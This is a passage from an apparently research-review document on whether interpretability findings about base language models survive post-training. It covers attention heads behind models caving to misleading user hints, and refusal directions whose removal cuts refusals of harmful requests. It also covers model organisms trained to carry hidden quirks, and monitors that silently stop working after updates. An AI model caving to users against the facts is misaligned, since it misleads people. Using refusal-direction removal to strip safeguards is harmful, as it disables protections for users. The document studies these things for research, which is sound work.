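These trends count against the idea that more capable models inevitably become harder to read. But the models were trained under interpretability constraints, so the trends only show what happens while those constraints apply. They also compare training runs of different sizes, and a single concept may change differently over the course of one run.

The pressure also acts mainly at the end of the network. The module gives each concept a fixed direction just before the prediction, but the layers below it determine which concepts are present. A rule that detects medical text, for example, could spread over more and more of those layers while the concept it activates kept its name and direction.

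## Whether mechanisms found before post-training survive it

Most of the mechanisms described so far form in pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. The resulting base model only continues the text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to make the better of two answers more likely, often by a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training favours those that earn a high reward. An explanation of the base model helps someone who deploys the assistant only if it still holds after these stages.

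Early studies suggested that mechanisms found before post-training would often survive it. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues studied how models keep track of entities in a text and found that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the model already had. Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over capabilities that the model retains. Lee and colleagues studied DPO training against toxic language the same year. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports their finding that the vectors promoting toxic words stayed in place, while the model learned distributed offsets that bypass them. The old mechanism therefore did not disperse, though the correction was distributed from the start.

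### A circuit for following hints

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) follows one mechanism through successive stages of post-training. Suppose a model correctly answers C to a multiple-choice question but switches to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues call this caving. They also tested three other misleading hints: a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong answer.

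To find the attention heads responsible, they replaced a head's output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same prompt without the hint. In the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, doing this to eight heads at once reversed 69 to 92 percent of the switches, pooled over the four kinds of hint. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent. The best eight heads in the larger Qwen-2.5-14B reversed only 44 percent, so its mechanism is more distributed.

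A common explanation for caving is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so post-training teaches models to agree. If post-training had built caving into these heads, restoring the base model's weights should reduce it. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base. It caved on 81 to 82 percent of the test questions, compared with 80 percent before. Copying weights can change how often these models cave, since copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised caving from 21 to 90 percent. The six-head result shows only that the difference doesn't lie in those weights, because a copied head still gets its input from the other layers.

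Base models also cave, but the usual comparison, in chat format, hides this. On questions that both models could answer without a hint, the Llama base model never caved in chat format, while Meta's assistant version caved on 48 percent. But the base model answers few questions correctly in that format, so it has few right answers to abandon. In plain text, which both models can read, the base model caved on 75 percent and the assistant on 58 percent.

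The base model needs little training to cave in chat format. Training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, raised its caving rate to between 86 and 94 percent. This was at least as high as the rate in the SFT model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found in Meta's assistant reversed 54 to 73 percent of the new switches, compared with 92 percent in Meta's assistant itself, so the newly tuned models probably rely partly on other heads. After training on 200 examples of code instead, caving was nearly as common, but the same heads reversed only 37 to 58 percent of the switches. Two short training runs can therefore produce similar behaviour that depends on the same heads to different degrees.

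### Swapping attention between checkpoints

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two open model families, have public checkpoints from several stages of post-training. Gupta and colleagues measured the checkpoints' susceptibility, which is how much a hint toward a wrong option raises that option's probability. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

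To find out what had changed, they swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns, meaning where each head attends. They ran the RL checkpoint on a prompt but made six middle layers use the patterns that the DPO checkpoint had produced on that prompt. Everything else still used the RL checkpoint's own weights. They also made the opposite swap. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the first swap removes is

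$$M = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{RL, swapped}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{DPO}}}$$

For example, if a hint raises the wrong option's probability by 0.30 in the DPO checkpoint and by 0.40 in the RL checkpoint, and the swap lowers the RL checkpoint's increase to 0.328, then $M$ is 0.72.

For hints of the form "I think the answer is B", $M$ was 0.72 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 in OLMo-2-7B. The opposite swap gave 0.73 and 0.62. Answers to prompts without hints stayed correct, so the swaps had not simply damaged the models.

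One of the controls failed. Gupta and colleagues had required in advance that the six middle layers move susceptibility more than twice as much as any control set. In Tulu, two random sets of layers moved it by 0.63 to 0.74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the head that does most to turn the hint into an answer. Swapping layer 17 alone moved susceptibility by 0.68 of the difference in one direction and 0.64 in the other. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded the layers already implicated, and none moved susceptibility by as much as 0.3 of the difference in either direction.

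The second round of controls is good evidence that the change is confined to one region of the network. But the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results, and they tested it on the same 57 questions, so a fresh set would make a stronger test. On two further kinds of hint, swapping the middle layers moved 0.48 to 0.78 of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

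Heads called readers, which a researcher might have examined first, accounted for at most part of the change. These heads attend mainly to the letter that the hint names, and they did so more often after RL. When Gupta and colleagues adjusted attention to the hint in only these heads to match the other checkpoint, susceptibility moved a little over a third of the way to the other checkpoint's level in OLMo and did not move towards it in Tulu.

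They conclude that post-training tunes when and how strongly a model uses an existing circuit. This is neither dispersal nor replacement, but they didn't search for the smallest sufficient set of heads at every stage, so the circuit could have gained or lost heads. The finding also applies mainly to multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, restoring the same heads reversed only 16 percent of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7 percent in Llama.

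### Tools made for the base model

Researchers often build probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders on one version of a model and want to reuse them on the next. A steering vector is a direction they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Du and colleagues tested whether two such directions still work after post-training.

The first direction represents truthfulness. They computed it by averaging a model's activations over true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. It can serve as a probe for whether the model treats a statement as true, or as a steering vector that changes the model's answer from "false" to "true". The second direction represents refusal, and they computed it in the same way from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how the base model's directions worked in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

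| Test on the Instruct model | No intervention | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, statements about cities | – | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Truth steering, same statements (1 = full effect) | – | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding it | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The truthfulness direction survived post-training almost intact, but the base model's refusal direction hardly worked. Across six sets of statements, the base model's truthfulness probe was at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than the Instruct model's own, and the steering effects differed by at most 0.04.

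This failure doesn't show that a working mechanism moved or dispersed, because the refusal direction had little effect on refusal even in the base model. That model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, and removing the direction lowered the rate to 17 percent. Post-training seems to have built most of the behaviour. A direction from Tulu's SFT model, which other developers trained from the same base, worked much better in Meta's model. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests to 36 percent, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 98 percent. Separate post-training programmes can evidently produce similar directions for a behaviour that the base model barely has.

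Du and colleagues also located where the models retrieve facts by transplanting activations from true statements into false ones. The resulting maps for the Llama base model and its post-trained versions correlated at about 0.98 or higher. When they transplanted activations between models, the post-trained model could nearly always use the base model's representation of a fact, but the base model often couldn't use the post-trained model's. So post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones. A probe made for the base model might still work on the post-trained model but miss part of what it now uses.

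Sparse autoencoders mostly transfer too. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that autoencoders trained on base models can usually reconstruct the activations of chat models, and later work has relied on this. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model of GPT-4o, to post-trained versions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares an autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, with one trained on the Instruct version. Inserting either into the Instruct model had nearly the same effect at five of the six layers tested. The effects differed only at the deepest layer, so representations there may be more sensitive to instruction tuning.

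A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well on average but reconstruct an important direction poorly. In Gemma, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found similar losses for base autoencoders and versions adapted to chat data. But the adapted ones reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base ones. The adapted ones therefore captured about 96 percent of the direction's squared length and the base ones about 74 percent (the squares of the cosine similarities). A base autoencoder may have no good feature for something the model learned later, and refusal comes up in too few tokens to affect the average much.

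### Using an old circuit to guide new training

Some developers find the circuit of components that matter for a task, then train only those components and freeze the rest of the model, hoping to preserve its other abilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They fine-tuned the models on one task while trying to preserve performance on another, and measured how much the circuit changed during fine-tuning.

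Their measure adds up the change in the causal effect of every connection between components. The total was substantial even for tasks the models had already mastered. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLP layers.

This measure can't separate the outcomes that matter for this conjecture. If every connection in a circuit became 50 percent stronger, the distance would be large even though the circuit had the same members. The hint-following circuit might be such a case. Some of the difference between attention and MLP layers may also be noise. Chen and colleagues compared rankings of connections computed from random fifths of the same data. The rankings correlated at 0.96 for MLP layers but only 0.78 for attention, so attention circuits would seem to change more even if training had changed neither.

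The training results are more informative. On an arithmetic task, updating only the 800 components in the original circuit worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 random ones. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, and restarted training with updates to only those components, which worked substantially better. The original circuit evidently lacked components that the fine-tuned model would depend on.

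They argue that such maps appear to work in published research because most of it concerns factual knowledge, which depends more on MLP layers. When they trained models to forget biological facts, the mapped components produced 73.6 percent forgetting and random ones 71.6 percent. For induction, the copying rule described earlier, the figures were 95.5 and 95.2 percent. The mapped components had a larger advantage for facts, which fits their argument, but the advantage was small in both cases.

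### The same behaviour in more and less readable forms

Training methods can also differ in how readable they leave a behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave oddly in order to test interpretability methods on them. Each model in the study had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts.

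They trained each quirk into a model in seven ways. Six added a round of training to a finished model, using example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, or preference pairs, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh altered some of the data in the model's original preference-training stage, which is closer to how a real model might pick up a quirk. They also made distilled models, or students, by training a clean model on conversations generated by a model with the quirk.

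A stronger quirk would be easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most had rates within 6 percentage points of that of the model trained by the seventh method.

Their main measure of readability uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers gave the oracle activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, usually after subtracting the activations of a reference model without the quirk. A second language model, which had not been told about the quirk, then tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. The score is how often the second model succeeded.

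| How the model got the quirk | Average score |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training within the original preference stage | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all directly trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |

Directly trained models were therefore about 2.5 times as readable on average as students. The students' average was lower for every quirk and both model families, by 5 to 55 percentage points. Three other methods showed similar trends on a selection of students. But the ranking of the direct training methods often changed from one quirk or method to another, and mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models, so chance probably doesn't explain the variation between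 methods.

The score measures how much a quirk shows in activations where it has no role, so a low score doesn't mean that the quirk is spread over many components. Suppose a model's interest in submarines were contained in a module that activated only when someone mentioned the military. A researcher who found the module could remove it cleanly, but the oracle would detect nothing, because it is tested only on unrelated prompts. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data is stylistically unnatural and leaves a signature. A student learns from its teacher's ordinary responses, so it would not inherit that signature.

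The students are also new models that learned the quirk from scratch, usually with a different architecture from their teachers, so the experiment didn't observe a mechanism dispersing as training continued. All the models had about a billion parameters, and their quirks were simple. The experiment does show that models can behave alike without being equally readable. If a developer replaces a model with a distilled copy that gives the same answers, an interpretability method that worked on the original may fail on the copy.

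### What to recheck after further training

Researchers rechecking findings after post-training should start with claims about behaviour that the new training targeted, since the base model's direction failed for refusal. They should then check dictionaries for the last layers and claims about particular attention heads. A truthfulness probe is more likely to have survived, but confirming that takes little work.

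Rechecking is much easier if researchers save their test prompts, the original scores and the scores of random controls. They can then run a specific test for each kind of claim.

| Claim about the earlier model | Test on the new one |
|---|---|
| These heads carry the behaviour | Ablate them and random sets of the same size, then search again and compare the smallest sufficient sets |
| This probe detects the property | Fit a new probe and compare both on the same labelled examples |
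| This vector controls the behaviour | Derive a new vector and compare how well each one induces and suppresses the behaviour |
| This dictionary describes the activations | Measure reconstruction on chat text at each layer, and separately for the directions that matter |

Comparing two directions by their angle isn't enough to tell whether they have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues found a direction that made the Llama base model cave on 87 percent of test questions. Another direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the first, did so on only 28 percent.

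A head chosen on the base model can also be a poor monitor of later checkpoints. For each of 15 checkpoints, Gupta and colleagues picked the head that attended most to the hint. The share of questions on which that head focused on the hinted letter correlated at 0.96 with caving, mostly because both were higher in post-trained models than in base models. When they chose a head once on the base model and kept it, the correlation across ten checkpoints was −0.47.

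Many base models do badly in chat format, so researchers should also include a prompt format that both the base model and its post-trained version handle well, and compare the two on questions that both answer correctly.

If a monitor stops raising alarms after an update, the behaviour may have disappeared or the monitor may have stopped working. Researchers can tell which only by testing the monitor on examples where the new model is known to show the behaviour. If the new model is a distilled one with a different architecture, the old head numbers and directions don't refer to anything in it, and researchers have to start the search again.
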